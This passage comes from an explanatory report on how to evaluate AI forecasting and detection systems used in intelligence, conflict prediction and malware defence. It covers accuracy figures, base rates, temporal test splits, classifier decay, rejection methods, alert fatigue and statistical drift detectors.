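All the data were unclassified, because the engineers from Silicon Valley had no security clearance and the staff wanted to share the results with Afghan forces. Analysts built the training data by finding attacks in press reports and then searching older images and posts for signs of preparation. The model therefore learned from attacks that journalists had noticed, and may have been worse at recognising attacks they had missed.

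Analysts reviewed Raven Sentry's output before anyone acted on it. They wrote weekly reports that named the places at risk and the likely dates, and compared them with classified images and intercepted signals. They had tuned the system like a cancer screening test, accepting some false alarms to avoid misses. They also marked the signs they found most informative, which the system then weighted more heavily. This may have improved the forecasts, but like SKYNET's additional training phones, it could also have taught the model what analysts already believed.

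Staff turnover caused a further problem because the analysts who had built the system knew its weaknesses, while their replacements might trust it without question. The team trained newcomers on the system's faults and told them to treat each warning as one unconfirmed report.

### An accuracy figure without a denominator

In October 2020, analysts judged that Raven Sentry had reached "approximately 70 percent accuracy". Spahr does not define accuracy, so the figure is as ambiguous as Maven's. He adds that in testing the system responded to more than 41 attacks in five violent provinces, usually more than 48 hours in advance. He does not report how many attacks it missed or how many false alarms it raised.

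The length of the warning period also affects how precision should be judged. One forecast said that insurgents would probably attack the provincial centre in Jalalabad between 1 and 12 July. If attacks on a place occur at random and average three a month, 70% of all 12-day periods will contain at least one. At an average of one a month, only 33% will. A precision of 70% would therefore be well above chance for a town attacked once a month, but no better than chance for one attacked three times a month. Unlike the EMBERS team, Spahr does not compare the forecasts with a simple one based on past frequency.

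The system ran full-time for about ten months, until the Afghan government fell in August 2021. The team had predicted attacks partly from the behaviour of foreign forces, but by then almost all of those forces had left, and the Taliban were taking over the country instead of raiding isolated centres. The old patterns may have become much less informative, but Spahr gives no accuracy figure for this period. The available evidence shows that experienced officers found the warnings useful, but it does not show how often the warnings were right.

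### How forecasts go out of date

Forecasting systems can lose the sources they depend on. Muthiah and colleagues tested this by removing some of EMBERS's data:

| Sources removed | Precision | Recall | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media | +79% | −33% | +30% |
| News and blogs | +35% | −14% | −55% |

If Twitter and Facebook had cut off access, analysts would have received fewer false alarms and, on average, earlier warnings. They could easily have mistaken this for an improvement while the system missed many more protests. (The changes appear to be relative. If so, precision before the test was at most 56%, because a rise of 79% would otherwise take it above 100%.)

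Changes to the software can have the same effect. In early 2015 the EMBERS team replaced the program that converted time expressions into dates. The new program did not support Portuguese, so the developers translated its Spanish rules. The translated rules missed phrases such as "em catorze dias" ("in fourteen days"). The planned-protest model needed a future date to issue a warning, so its performance in Brazil declined sharply. In March about a million Brazilians demonstrated against President Dilma Rousseff, and EMBERS forecast the start of the protests but not their sudden growth.

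In this case the model's input had changed, although the world had not. Language experts later corrected the rules. A daily count of the dates the program found in Portuguese texts would probably have revealed the fault before the protests, without requiring any ground truth.

People also change how they communicate. Mexican protesters held a national demonstration on 1 December 2014, the anniversary of President Enrique Peña Nieto's inauguration, and promoted it with the hashtag #1Dmx. EMBERS did not recognise the hashtag as a date. It forecast a nationwide protest for that day but failed to identify the individual cities, and so missed a very large spike in protests. Protesters who want to avoid the police could also organise in private chat groups. The planned protest model would then find fewer announcements, as it would if people had become more satisfied.

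An armed opponent has an even stronger reason to adapt, as the makers of malicious software have done for years. Spahr expects adversaries to learn how to trick such systems and corrupt their data. Insurgents who knew which warning signs Raven Sentry used could send a few men along an old route as a decoy, or attack under a full moon. Spahr concludes that a model needs analysts and engineers to maintain it continuously, because the war and the sources of information keep changing.

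The ground truth can drift as well. Both EMBERS and the MITRE analysts who scored its warnings relied on newspapers. If a government stopped newspapers from reporting protests, the analysts would find fewer protests and would count some correct warnings as false alarms.

### When a warning prevents the event

A forecast can also appear wrong because someone acted on it. Raven Sentry's warnings helped commanders decide where to send surveillance and strike aircraft. If insurgents saw the aircraft and went home, the warning would have succeeded, but the record would show a warning with no attack.

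Suppose insurgents are planning 100 attacks. A system issues 100 warnings, of which 70 are correct, and troops prevent half of the attacks they know about.

| | Nobody acts | Troops prevent half of the forecast attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings followed by an attack | 70 | 35 |
| Warnings not followed by an attack | 30 | 65 |
| Attacks without a warning | 30 | 30 |
| Apparent precision | 70% | 35% |
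| Apparent recall | 70% | 54% |

The forecasts are equally good in both columns. If every forecast attack were prevented, apparent precision and recall would both fall to zero, because the record would contain only the attacks that the system had missed.

Retraining could then do harm, because the new data would contain 65 cases in which the usual warning signs preceded no attack, and the model would learn to give those signs less weight. This is real drift that the system itself has caused. If commanders responded to the apparent decline by ignoring the warnings, the attacks would return.

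If a forecast leads police to arrive in large numbers, they may provoke a riot that would not otherwise have occurred. The false alarm would then look like a correct warning.

An agency can reduce the confusion by recording what it did after each warning and looking for other evidence of a plan, such as hidden weapons, captured fighters or a public call to protest that the organisers later withdrew. It could also measure precision using only the warnings that nobody acted on, but these are likely to be less convincing, so the result would probably be too low. Ignoring warnings at random would give a fair measurement, but no commander could justify leaving a town undefended for that purpose.

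EMBERS largely avoided this difficulty because its warnings went to IARPA and MITRE for scoring, not to the governments concerned. Muthiah and colleagues, who developed it, suggest that if governments used such a system, officials could respond to a grievance in time for the protesters to cancel. They also acknowledge that both democratic and undemocratic governments could abuse the forecasts. Whether a government prevented a protest by addressing the grievance or by arresting the organisers, a table of warnings and events would show only a warning with no protest.

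### Conflict forecasts and the assumption of no change

Researchers who forecast wars publish more of their results than intelligence services do. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition organised by VIEWS, an early-warning project run by researchers in Uppsala and Oslo. Teams forecast how many people would die in armed conflicts each month from July 2024 to June 2025. They had to give a range of possible numbers with probabilities, and the organisers scored the forecasts as the real figures came in.

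The organisers also entered simple benchmarks. One, called Conflictology, uses a place's monthly death tolls from the past year as its forecast, which is close to assuming that nothing will change. As of February 2025, Conflictology was ahead of all the teams from the 13 participating research institutions, for both whole countries and smaller areas, according to the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO).

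One of the closest competitors was a machine-learning system from the University of the Bundeswehr Munich. In *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees*, Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues (2025) also tested it on earlier years. They divided Africa and the Middle East into 13,110 squares, each about 55 kilometres across at the equator, and forecast the deaths in each square up to a year ahead. The table gives the average error of their main model and three simple forecasts, measured by comparing the whole range of predicted death counts with the actual count.

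| Year | Machine learning | Last known month continues | Conflictology | No deaths anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.130 | 0.386 | 0.192 | 0.144 |
| 2019 | 0.101 | 0.144 | 0.118 | 0.115 |
| 2020 | 0.118 | 0.165 | 0.128 | 0.132 |
| 2021 | 0.925 | 0.970 | 0.930 | 0.940 |
| 2022 | 1.127 | 1.457 | 1.142 | 1.138 |
| 2023 | 0.215 | 9.750 | 0.524 | 0.224 |

The model beat the forecast of no change in all six years. The no-change forecast's enormous error in 2023 probably comes from Ethiopia. The data for that forecast ended in October 2022, during some of the worst fighting of the Tigray war, and a ceasefire followed in November. The forecast continued the October figures and so predicted another year of mass killing.

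A forecast of peace everywhere was much harder to beat. In an average month, fewer than 0.4% of the squares (about 50 of the 13,110) have a conflict death, so this forecast is right more than 99% of the time even though it is useless. The model's error was 1% to 12% lower than this forecast's, and 0.3% to 10% lower than that of the best of the five simple forecasts in each year.

Mittermaier and colleagues argue that these margins understate the benefit, because peaceful squares dominate the average. In a simulation, small differences in the score corresponded to sizeable differences in forecast quality. Their models also clearly outperformed the benchmarks when they compared only countries and years with some violence. They report that they eventually ranked first among all contributions for small areas in the live competition. This is a good result against other teams, but it does not establish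 that they overtook Conflictology, which was a benchmark rather than a contribution.

The base rate depends greatly on the size of the area. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025) reports that 77 countries (40%) had at least one conflict death between August 2024 and July 2025. A warning that a country will have at least one conflict death within a year will therefore often be correct, but it is seldom useful.

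Even the better models predict where people will die more reliably than when. The Munich model gave one square in Cameroon, near the Nigerian border, a less than 1% chance of any deaths, and then many people died there. Its false alarms tended to be in quiet squares next to active fighting. Voutaz considers short-term conflict forecasts inadequate because violence often stays low for a long time before a sudden event. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) limits its forecasts to six months because twelve months is probably further ahead than such models can reliably predict.

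Performance also varied greatly from year to year. The Munich team let its software choose between regional models and one for the whole area, based on which had done better recently. Using only one or two years of results led to worse choices than using three, because a model's success in one year was a poor guide to the next. An agency that switches to whichever system did best last year may run into the same problem.

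Language models offer another approach, although the evidence here comes from an older model. *Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?* (2025) asked GPT-4 whether conflict in five countries would escalate, decline, continue unchanged or be absent in the following month, using only what it had learned in training. Its accuracy ranged from 17% for Somalia to 75% for Sudan. But its precision for Sudan, averaged over the four possible answers, was 18.6%, a quarter of its accuracy, as it would be if GPT-4 had given the same answer every month.

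## Malware classifiers facing opponents who adapt

Malicious software, or malware, is probably the best public source of figures on how a detector's accuracy declines when its opponents want it to fail. Insurgents who change their habits leave few records for measuring how much a forecast has worsened, whereas malware authors leave hundreds of thousands. A phone app's file does not change after it is collected, so researchers can train a classifier on apps from one year, run it on those from every later year and count its errors. They know roughly when each app appeared and can usually get a reliable label, malicious or harmless, within about a year.

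Most of these classifiers examine an app without running it. They list its features, such as the permissions it requests, the operating system functions it calls and the internet addresses in its code, and compare them with those of known apps. Malware authors earn money from apps that evade detection, so they change the features that expose them. They can call a different function to do the same job, or hide a feature. *LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoumniBot, Android malware that disguises the file in which an app declares its components and permissions.

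The labels usually come from VirusTotal, a service that runs a file through many antivirus programs. Researchers commonly call an app malicious if at least four programs flag it and harmless if none does, and they leave out the rest. Haque and colleagues found that later data no longer supported the malicious label for 5% of the samples from 2017, 3% of those from 2018, and fewer than 1% in every other year. These labels are much better ground truth than most intelligence services have, but malware that every antivirus program misses is labeled harmless, so the miss rates below may be too low.

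### How a random split lets a classifier see the future

Developers of malware classifiers used to report F1 scores as high as 0.99, where 1 means perfect recall and precision. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) suspected that the tests were too easy. They collected 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious, and tested two well-known classifiers, Drebin and MaMaDroid, in several ways.

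The usual test was cross-validation, which randomly divides the apps into training and test data. Malware comes in families of closely related programs, and a random split puts some members of nearly every family in the training data. A classifier tested on an app from early 2015 may have been trained on members of the same family from 2016. In real use, the training data has no examples of a new family when it first appears.

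| How the researchers divided the apps | Drebin, F1 | MaMaDroid, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Training on later apps, testing on earlier ones | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Harmless and malicious apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Training on 2014, testing on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Only the last row resembles real use. The third row contains a subtler mistake, taking the malware from an old collection and the harmless apps from a recent one. The classifier can then learn to tell old apps from new ones, for example by detecting functions that did not exist when the malware was written.

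Pendlebury and colleagues propose three rules for a fair test:

- Every training app must be older than every test app.
- The harmless and malicious apps in each test period must come from the same period.
- The share of malware in the test must match its share in the real world, which they put at about 10% for Android.

The third rule concerns the base rate, the share of apps that are malicious, and breaking it can hide a classifier's weaknesses. Trained on data that were 90% malware, MaMaDroid had an F1 score on later apps of 0.96 when 90% of them were malicious and 0.30 when 10% were. A program that called every app malicious would score 0.95 in the first test and 0.18 in the second. The highest scores in MaMaDroid's original paper came from a test with 86% malware.

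### One number for two years of decay

A single F1 score for a two-year test does not show when the errors occurred. Pendlebury and colleagues therefore calculate the score for each month and take the area under the resulting curve, which they call the area under time, or AUT. For a measure f (such as F1) over N months, it is

AUT(f, N) = 1 / (N − 1) × the sum of [f(month k) + f(month k + 1)] / 2, for k from 1 to N − 1

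AUT is close to the average monthly score, with the first and last months given half weight. A classifier with a perfect score every month has an AUT of 1.

Over 24 months, the AUT for F1 was 0.58 for Drebin, 0.32 for MaMaDroid and 0.64 for a neural network that used the same features as Drebin. A buyer going by the scores in the original papers would have chosen MaMaDroid, which did worst. AUT also doesn't show how performance changes over time, so a classifier whose F1 falls steadily from 0.9 to 0.3 gets the same 0.6 as one that stays at 0.6. Drebin beat the neural network for the first few months, so an agency that could retrain often might still prefer Drebin.

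Most of Drebin's errors were misses. It raised 965 false alarms in two years but missed 3,851 malicious apps, more than half of the roughly 7,000 in the test. Training it on equal numbers of harmless and malicious apps reduced the misses to 1,793 and increased the false alarms to 3,728. Many agencies would accept this trade-off of about 1.3 extra false alarms for each additional malicious app found.

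### Twelve years of apps

The LAMDA collection extends such tests to more than a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, with 2015 missing. Haque and colleagues trained four conventional classifiers on apps from 2013 and 2014, and held out the last month of each year as a test with little drift. LightGBM, which combines many decision trees, was the most accurate in that test. Its average F1 fell from 97% there to 59% on apps from 2016 and 2017, and to 47% on those from 2018 to 2025.

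The miss rate rose from 1.7% to 51% and then 64%, while the false positive rate fell from 2.7% to 1.9% and then 1.3%. Haque and colleagues attribute the low false positive rate to harmless apps behaving more consistently over time. The table applies these rates to 10,000 apps, of which 1,000 are malicious.

| Test apps from | True detections | False alarms | Queue | Precision | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
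| 2013 and 2014 | 983 | 242 | 1,225 | 80% | 17 |
| 2016 and 2017 | 495 | 167 | 662 | 75% | 505 |
| 2018 to 2025 | 359 | 117 | 476 | 75% | 641 |

An analyst who checked every flagged app would find about as many false alarms per detection as before, even though the classifier now missed almost two-thirds of the malware instead of 2%. Unlike in the missile launcher example, the number of flagged apps would fall by more than half, because malware makes up a tenth of all apps.

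F1 scores fell unevenly, dropping sharply between 2016 and 2017, recovering from 2019 to 2022 and dropping again in 2024. The figures for 2024 and 2025 are weak because the collection contains only 794 malicious apps from 2024 and 23 from 2025, and the average gives each year equal weight. Changes in the base rate also affect F1, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of drift. At a false positive rate of 1.3%, the 44,640 harmless apps from 2025 would produce about 580 false alarms, so a classifier that found all 23 malicious ones would still have an F1 of only 7%. The miss rate is a safer guide, although 23 apps are too few to measure it well.

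How fast a classifier decays also depends on the dataset. On API Graph, an older set of Android apps from 2012 to 2018, LightGBM's miss rate rose from 22% to 48% within two years of the training data and was 45% after that. Both results are for classifiers that nobody updated, whereas antivirus companies update theirs constantly.

Retraining helps, but how much depends on which data the developers keep. Haque and colleagues trained a neural network on apps from one year after another, then tested it on apps from all the years. When they retrained it each time on everything collected so far, its average F1 was 89%. When they used only the newest year's apps, the average was 73%, because the network became worse at recognizing older malware. Adding a small sample of old apps to the newest year's data brought the average to 81%. *TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of the earlier study, also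 found that classifiers may perform inconsistently over time even with retraining.

### Passing doubtful apps to an analyst

Developers can also use rejection, in which the classifier sets aside doubtful decisions, whether to flag an app or to clear it. An analyst then examines those apps.

Transcend, which other researchers published in 2017, rejects apps that fit poorly with the training data. Its successor appears in work by Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020), in *Transcending TRANSCEND*. The simplest version works as follows:

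1. Developers divide the older, labelled apps into a training set and a calibration set, and train the classifier on the first.
2. They give each calibration app a nonconformity score, which measures how poorly it fits its class. Drebin separates harmless from malicious apps with a boundary, and an app close to the boundary gets a high score.
3. When a new app arrives, the classifier labels it as usual, and the software calculates its nonconformity score for that label.
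4. The software works out the share of calibration apps in the same class that fit as badly or worse. This share is the p-value. If 20 of 1,000 malicious calibration apps do, the p-value is 0.02.
5. If the p-value is below the threshold for that class, the software rejects the decision and sends the app to an analyst.

The developers choose the two thresholds by trying many combinations on the calibration apps. Barbero and colleagues looked for the pair that gave the highest F1 among accepted apps while rejecting less than 15% of all apps.

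Researchers trained Drebin on apps from 2014 and tested it month by month until the end of 2018, on a collection with about 10% malware. Without rejection, Drebin became worse than random guessing in under a year. The AUT for F1 over the 48 months was 0.44 without rejection and 0.76 for the apps whose classifications the simplest version of the rejection method accepted. A more elaborate version, which trained ten classifiers on different parts of the data and accepted a decision only if most of them accepted it, raised the AUT from 0.48 to 0.95.

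Rejecting the decisions that Drebin itself rated least likely to be right worked much less well, with an AUT of only 0.53 for the ten classifiers. After the malware has changed, a classifier can give high confidence scores to wrong decisions, so an analyst should not treat a high score as evidence that the model still fits.

The 0.95 also describes only the apps on which the software made a decision. The gain comes from giving difficult apps to people, and rejection does not make the classifier better at recognising new malware. The software rejected an average of 26 apps a day out of about 142, so analysts would have had to examine nearly one in five. The number of rejections rose each year as drift increased.

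Barbero and colleagues compare this with an estimate that an average company can label 80 samples a day by hand. That comparison understates the workload, because their apps were only a sample of those being collected. AndroZoo, the archive they came from, had gathered more than 8.5 million apps by early 2019, or about 2,500 a day. Rejecting the same share of those would give analysts nearly 500 apps a day, about six times the estimated capacity.

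It is also uncertain how many of the rejected apps needed an analyst. For two of the three versions, F1 among rejected apps was zero, and Barbero and colleagues conclude that the classifier would have been wrong about all of them. But F1 does not count harmless apps that a classifier correctly labels harmless. At 26 a day, the software rejected about 38,000 apps in four years, while the five-year collection contained only 26,387 malicious ones. Roughly 12,000 or more of the rejected apps must therefore have been harmless, and Drebin may have classified many of these correctly.

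These results are still more credible than those for the original Transcend, whose developers simulated drift by joining two collections of apps. By one measure, the training and test malware in that experiment differed more than three times as much as in the new one, which made changed apps easier to spot. The original method also retrained the classifier once for every training app. On the new data, this would have taken an estimated 1.9 years of processor time, compared with 11.5 hours for the simplest new version.

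Rejection cannot help if malware imitates harmless apps well enough, because the malware then gets a high p-value and passes as harmless. Other methods of spotting unfamiliar apps can also fail on harder data. CADE, which measures how far an app lies from the centre of each known class, had an F1 of 0.89 on API Graph but 0.44 on LAMDA, where it missed 47% of the malware and wrongly flagged 17% of the harmless apps.

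### Using the analyst's answer

After an analyst examines a doubtful app, the developers can add it to the training data. Active learning does this deliberately by having people label the apps the classifier is least certain about. Pendlebury and colleagues compared the effort this takes with the effort required by a simpler kind of rejection based on Drebin's own probabilities. The table covers two years and about 72,000 apps.

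| Method | Apps for people to examine | AUT for F1 |
|---|---|---|
| No update | 0 | 0.58 |
| Reject doubtful apps | 10,283 | 0.72 |
| Label the most doubtful 1% and retrain monthly | 709 | 0.71 |
| Label 5% | 3,589 | 0.78 |
| Label 25% | 17,989 | 0.82 |
| Label everything | 71,988 | 0.82 |

Labelling about one app a day improved the score almost as much as setting aside 14 a day, because each label also improved later decisions. Labelling more than 25% brought no further benefit. With the normal training data, rejection lowered MaMaDroid's score from 0.32 to 0.28.

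These figures depend on people labeling every app correctly within the month. The experiment used antivirus verdicts that had been given time to stabilize, but an analyst who sees a new kind of malware will sometimes mislabel it.

Letting a classifier label its own training data avoids manual labelling but can worsen its performance. DroidEvolver, another system that Barbero and colleagues tested, updates itself with its own predictions. Its performance held fairly steady for most of two years, then deteriorated in the last four months as it trained on its incorrect predictions.

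### Alerts in a security centre

Malware detection is one of several sources of alerts in a security operations centre, the office where a large organisation watches its networks for attacks. Other software there looks for suspicious logins, unusual traffic and changes to files. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites reports of systems at large companies that take in tens or hundreds of billions of events a day and raise hundreds or thousands of alerts per shift.

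In one large centre, researchers could link only about 0.01% of the daily alerts to real attacks. At that rate, analysts who receive 1,000 alerts a day would see one linked to an attack every ten days. If each alert took three minutes to review, reviewing them all would take 50 hours of work a day.

Some of the other 99.99% are correct alerts about harmless activity. If an administrator scans the company's network for weak points as part of the job, an alert reporting the scan is correct, but an analyst will probably call it a false alarm. A count of false alarms that includes such cases is a poor measure of how well the detector works. Retraining the detector to recognise scans better would not help. It needs a list of the scans the administrators have planned, just as Maven's vehicle detector could label a car correctly but needed other information to determine whether the car was a threat.

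Alert fatigue is the decline in analysts' work under this load. Ndichu and colleagues describe it with three quantities: the share of alerts that nobody investigates, the share of harmless alerts that analysts wrongly judge malicious, and the loss of accuracy over a shift. Each centre has to decide how much of these it can tolerate. The evidence that accuracy declines comes largely from analysts' own impressions, so it is weaker than the evidence from experiments on rare targets in visual search.

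Tired analysts cope by writing rules that suppress a whole class of alerts, skimming the list by severity, or trusting the software's severity score, which is a form of automation bias. Capable attackers can exploit each habit. If the centre has suppressed all alerts about network scans, an intruder can scan freely. The suppressed alerts are also missing from the record of what analysts looked at, so analysts can't tell from the queue when scans stop being harmless.

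AI systems can take over some of this work. Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 119 publications, including 87 core studies, and sorted the methods into four stages: removing alerts that are almost certainly harmless, ranking the rest, grouping those that belong to the same attack, and using a language model to summarise an incident for the analyst. Grouping can save much of the work because one intrusion may set off many alerts.

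Their main criticism is that few of the core studies tested a system in a working centre with real analysts, and that most of the studies they tabulated on grouping alerts used public test data or simulated attacks. So there are many promising methods but little proof that they keep working as networks and attackers change.

The tests recommended for alert filters follow the same logic as the rules for malware classifiers. Developers should train on earlier alerts, test on later ones, and report how performance declines. They should also compare how much each filter shortens the queue at the same miss rate. To test a ranking, they should evaluate only as many of the top alerts as analysts can handle in a day, a limit that resembles RAND's threshold rule. They should then compare the result with simply sorting by severity.

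### What other intelligence work can borrow

The rules for a fair test apply wherever the data have dates. EMBERS followed the first rule automatically, because MITRE scored its warnings against protests that had not been reported when it issued them. The NSA's test of SKYNET did not follow it, because the test left out one courier phone at a time regardless of when the agency had identified that phone. With only seven phones, dividing them by date would have left almost nothing to test on.

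The examples of each class should come from the same sources as well as the same periods. If engineers train a detector on missile sites photographed by one satellite and empty ground photographed by another, it may learn to distinguish the satellites rather than the sites. Testing it on a random split of the same pictures would not reveal this, because the training and test images would contain the same clue.

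The speed at which malware classifiers decay does not carry over to algorithms that detect military sites. A malware author can rewrite an app in an afternoon, test it against commercial antivirus programs and release it the same day. An army can put up camouflage nets overnight, but it needs months to build a new type of missile site and may not know which features a foreign detector relies on.

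Rejection may also work less well for intelligence services than in these experiments, because the services seldom get reliable labels. A malware analyst can run a doubtful app on an isolated phone and watch what it does, but an intelligence analyst has no such test for a doubtful phone record from Pakistan and may have to return the case to the queue unresolved.

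## Drift monitors and their own false alarms

An agency that cannot get reliable labels for single items also has trouble telling whether the algorithm as a whole still works. A drift detector can do part of this checking. It is a statistical test that compares recent data or errors with a reference period and raises an alert when they differ. *Diagnosing Concept Drift with Visual Analytics* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes two main families of detectors, those that track a model's error rate, which requires true labels, and those that compare the data themselves, which does not.

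### Following the error rate

João Gama and colleagues introduced the Drift Detection Method (DDM) in 2004, and researchers still use it as a standard of comparison. After i items with known answers, DDM calculates the error rate p and its standard deviation s:

s = √(p × (1 − p) / i)

The Drift Detection Method (DDM) tracks a model's error rate, p, and the standard deviation of that rate, s. It stores their values from the point when p + s was lowest as p_min and s_min. It issues a warning when p + s reaches p_min + 2 × s_min and signals drift when the sum reaches p_min + 3 × s_min.

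Suppose a classifier gets 10% of its first 1,000 items wrong. The standard deviation of that error rate is about 0.95%, and DDM declares drift when the overall error rate plus its standard deviation reaches about 12.8%. If the error rate on new items doubles to 20%, the overall error rate climbs slowly, and DDM will typically issue a warning after about 110 further items and declare drift after about 240. ADWIN, another well-known detector, instead keeps only a window of recent results. It tries splitting the window into older and newer parts, and drops the older part when the two averages differ by more than chance would explain.

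This kind of test fails when targets are rare. In the launcher example, the algorithm made 1,010 errors per million items when tested, and 1,055 after new camouflage halved its recall. If DDM took the first million items as its reference, its warning level would be about 1,074 errors per million and its drift level about 1,105. Apart from chance fluctuations, it would never raise an alert, even if someone supplied the true answer for every item.

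DDM would work well if it received only the real targets. The miss rate among them jumps from 10% to 55%, so with a reference period of 100 launchers, DDM would declare drift after about 15 more. But those 15 must include the launchers the algorithm missed, and an agency does not know about those.

Labels also arrive late. *Automatic Model Monitoring for Data Streams* (Pinto, Sampaio and Bizarro, 2019) deals with detecting payment fraud, where confirmation can take weeks. Until then, an error-rate detector has no confirmed errors to count.

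### Comparing data without the true answers

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test takes one feature at a time, such as the brightness of an image. For every value x, it works out the share F(x) of items at or below x, once for the reference period and once for the new items. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two:

D = max |F_new(x) − F_ref(x)|

At the 5% level, with n new items and a much larger reference set, the test raises an alert if D exceeds about 1.36 / √n, which is 0.096 for 200 new images. If 30% of the reference images and 42% of the new ones are darker than some shade of grey, D is at least 0.12 and the test raises an alert.

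The population stability index (PSI), which banks use to monitor credit scores, sorts the values of a feature into bins. If e is the share of reference items in a bin and a is the share of new items, then

PSI = sum over all bins of (a − e) × ln(a / e)

The population stability index (PSI) is zero when each bin's share of items matches its share in the reference data, and a common rule is to raise an alert when PSI exceeds 0.2. Suppose each of ten bins held 10% of the reference items. If one bin now holds 25%, three hold 5% each and the rest are unchanged, PSI is about 0.24.

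A drift monitor can run the same tests on the model's scores. Pinto and colleagues built a system called SAMM, which compares the scores from the latest half-day or so with those from roughly the three days before. When the difference is unusually large, SAMM trains a second model to tell the two periods apart and reports the events and features that distinguish them. They tried it on more than 22 million real transactions from five sources and sent 100 of its reports to fraud experts, who judged that it could find useful anomalies. SAMM is meant for changes that take hours or days. If an army replaced its lorries over two years, the three-day reference period would move along with the change, and SAMM might never raise an alert.

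These tests would miss the change when the fishing boats began to carry weapons, because the boats' transponder records looked the same as before. *Time to Retrain?* (Pham, Premkumar and colleagues, 2024) points out that detectors that work without labels rely on the assumption that real drift comes with a change in the inputs.

Tests on single features also miss changes in how features combine. An army might drive as many lorries and make as many night journeys as before, but now use the lorries at night. Some detectors compare all features jointly to catch such changes.

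| What changes | Error-rate detector, labels from the checked queue | Detector that compares inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Snow makes harmless objects resemble targets | alert once analysts have checked the queue | alert at once |
| Fishing boats start to carry weapons | alert only if someone boards the boats | no alert |
| A few launchers get new camouflage | usually no alert | usually no alert |
| Harmless seasonal change | no alert | alert |

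In the third row, at most 0.01% of a million images change. That is too few for a KS test to detect, because with a million images the test requires a gap of about 0.14 percentage points between the distributions.

Testing only the flagged items looks more promising. When recall halves, the share of real launchers in the queue falls from 8.3% to 4.3%. If launchers score higher than all the false alarms, the distribution of scores shifts by up to 4.0 points. The KS test can detect a shift of 4.2 points with one queue of 1,045 items and 3.0 points with two queues combined, so an alert could come within days. The shift would be smaller if the scores of launchers and false alarms overlapped, and analysts could not tell from the alert whether the launchers had left or were hidden.

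### Fifty tests a day

A model may use dozens of features, and an agency may test each of them for drift every day. At the 5% level, a single test raises a false alert on one day in 20 when nothing has changed. With 50 independent features, the chance of a day with no false alerts is 0.95^50, or about 8%. The agency would therefore get at least one false alert on about 92% of days, and an average of 2.5 a day.

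The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error level by the number of tests. Each feature then has an error level of 0.1%, and the chance of any false alert falls to about 4.9% a day. Over a month, the chance is still 78%, because the correction accounts for the 50 features but not the 30 days of testing.

A stricter significance level makes the test less sensitive. At the 0.1% level, the KS test signals drift only when the gap exceeds about 1.95 / √n, which for 200 items is 0.138 instead of 0.096. To detect the smaller gap at the stricter level, the agency would have to collect about twice as many items before testing.

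Real features are rarely independent. Brightness, contrast and colour all shift when it snows, so the false alerts tend to fall on the same days and the uncorrected figure is lower than 92%. The Bonferroni correction is therefore stricter than necessary.

Drift monitors have a base rate problem too. Suppose harmful changes begin on four days a year. With the correction, the monitor raises false alerts on about 18 of the other 361 days. If it catches three of the four changes, about 3 of its 21 alerts are correct, a precision of about 14%. Without the correction, engineers would get a false alert nearly every day and would soon stop reading the alerts.

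This counts only alerts that arise by chance. Large batches also trigger alerts about real but harmless differences. With a million images a day, a rise of 0.2 percentage points in the share of cloudy pictures is enough for an alert at the 5% level. The change is real, but it may have no effect on recall or precision.

### Thirty simulated days

In the workshop paper *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) measured how often five drift detectors raise false alarms in continuous use. He used about 30,000 records of people's income, age and other details from a public dataset with 14 features. On each of 30 simulated days, he drew a random batch of these records and compared it with the reference data. The underlying data never changed, so every alarm was false. He repeated this five times for each batch size between 50 and 500.

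He then made the people in the batches gradually older over ten days, by up to 5, 10, 15 or 20 years, and counted the days on which each of five detectors raised an alarm. Besides PSI and the KS test, he used MMD and LSDD, which compare all features jointly, and adversarial validation, in which a classifier is trained to distinguish new records from reference records.

| Detector | False alarm days in 30, batches of 50 | False alarm days in 30, batches of 200 | Drift days with an alarm, 5-year shift | Drift days with an alarm, 20-year shift | Average delay, 20-year shift |
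|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | 30.0 | 1.6 | 40% | 84% | 2.6 days |
| KS | 0.4 | 0.2 | 30% | 90% | 2.0 days |
| LSDD | 0.6 | 0.2 | 8% | 74% | 3.6 days |
| MMD | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0% | 0% | no detection |
| Adversarial validation | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0% | 46% | 6.4 days |

PSI raised an alarm every day with batches of 50, on 29 days with batches of 100 and on about 12 days with batches of 150. The alarms nearly disappeared with batches of 250. Small samples fill the bins unevenly by chance. With ten bins and a large reference set, this alone produces an average PSI of about 9 / n, where n is the batch size. That is 0.18 for 50 items and 0.045 for 200, compared with an alarm level of 0.2. Agencies that divide their images by region, camera and time of day may soon be testing batches this small.

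MMD raised almost no false alarms, but it also failed to detect a 20-year increase in people's ages, so a low number of false alarms is not enough to recommend a detector. Singh attributes this failure to MMD's default settings, which respond poorly to a change in a single feature.

Smaller shifts took longer to detect. The KS test took 7.4 days on average to detect the 5-year shift, by which time most of the ten-day change had already happened.

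Some of these results are doubtful. A single test at the 5% level should raise about 1.5 false alarms in 30 days, and 14 independent tests should raise at least one on about half the days. The KS test raised only 0 to 0.4. Singh writes that the Bonferroni correction substantially reduced false alarms, but his tables show identical numbers with and without it at every batch size. He also gives the corrected level as 0.007, although 5% divided by 14 is 0.0036. Perhaps the software had applied a correction in both cases. The finding about PSI and small batches is large enough to hold despite these problems, but the KS test should be repeated to check its low figures.

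The simulation drew each batch from the reference data, which also removed the effects of weekends, holidays and weather. Real intelligence data would include these effects, so a detector should raise more unnecessary alarms on it than in this simulation.

### When several alarms concern one change

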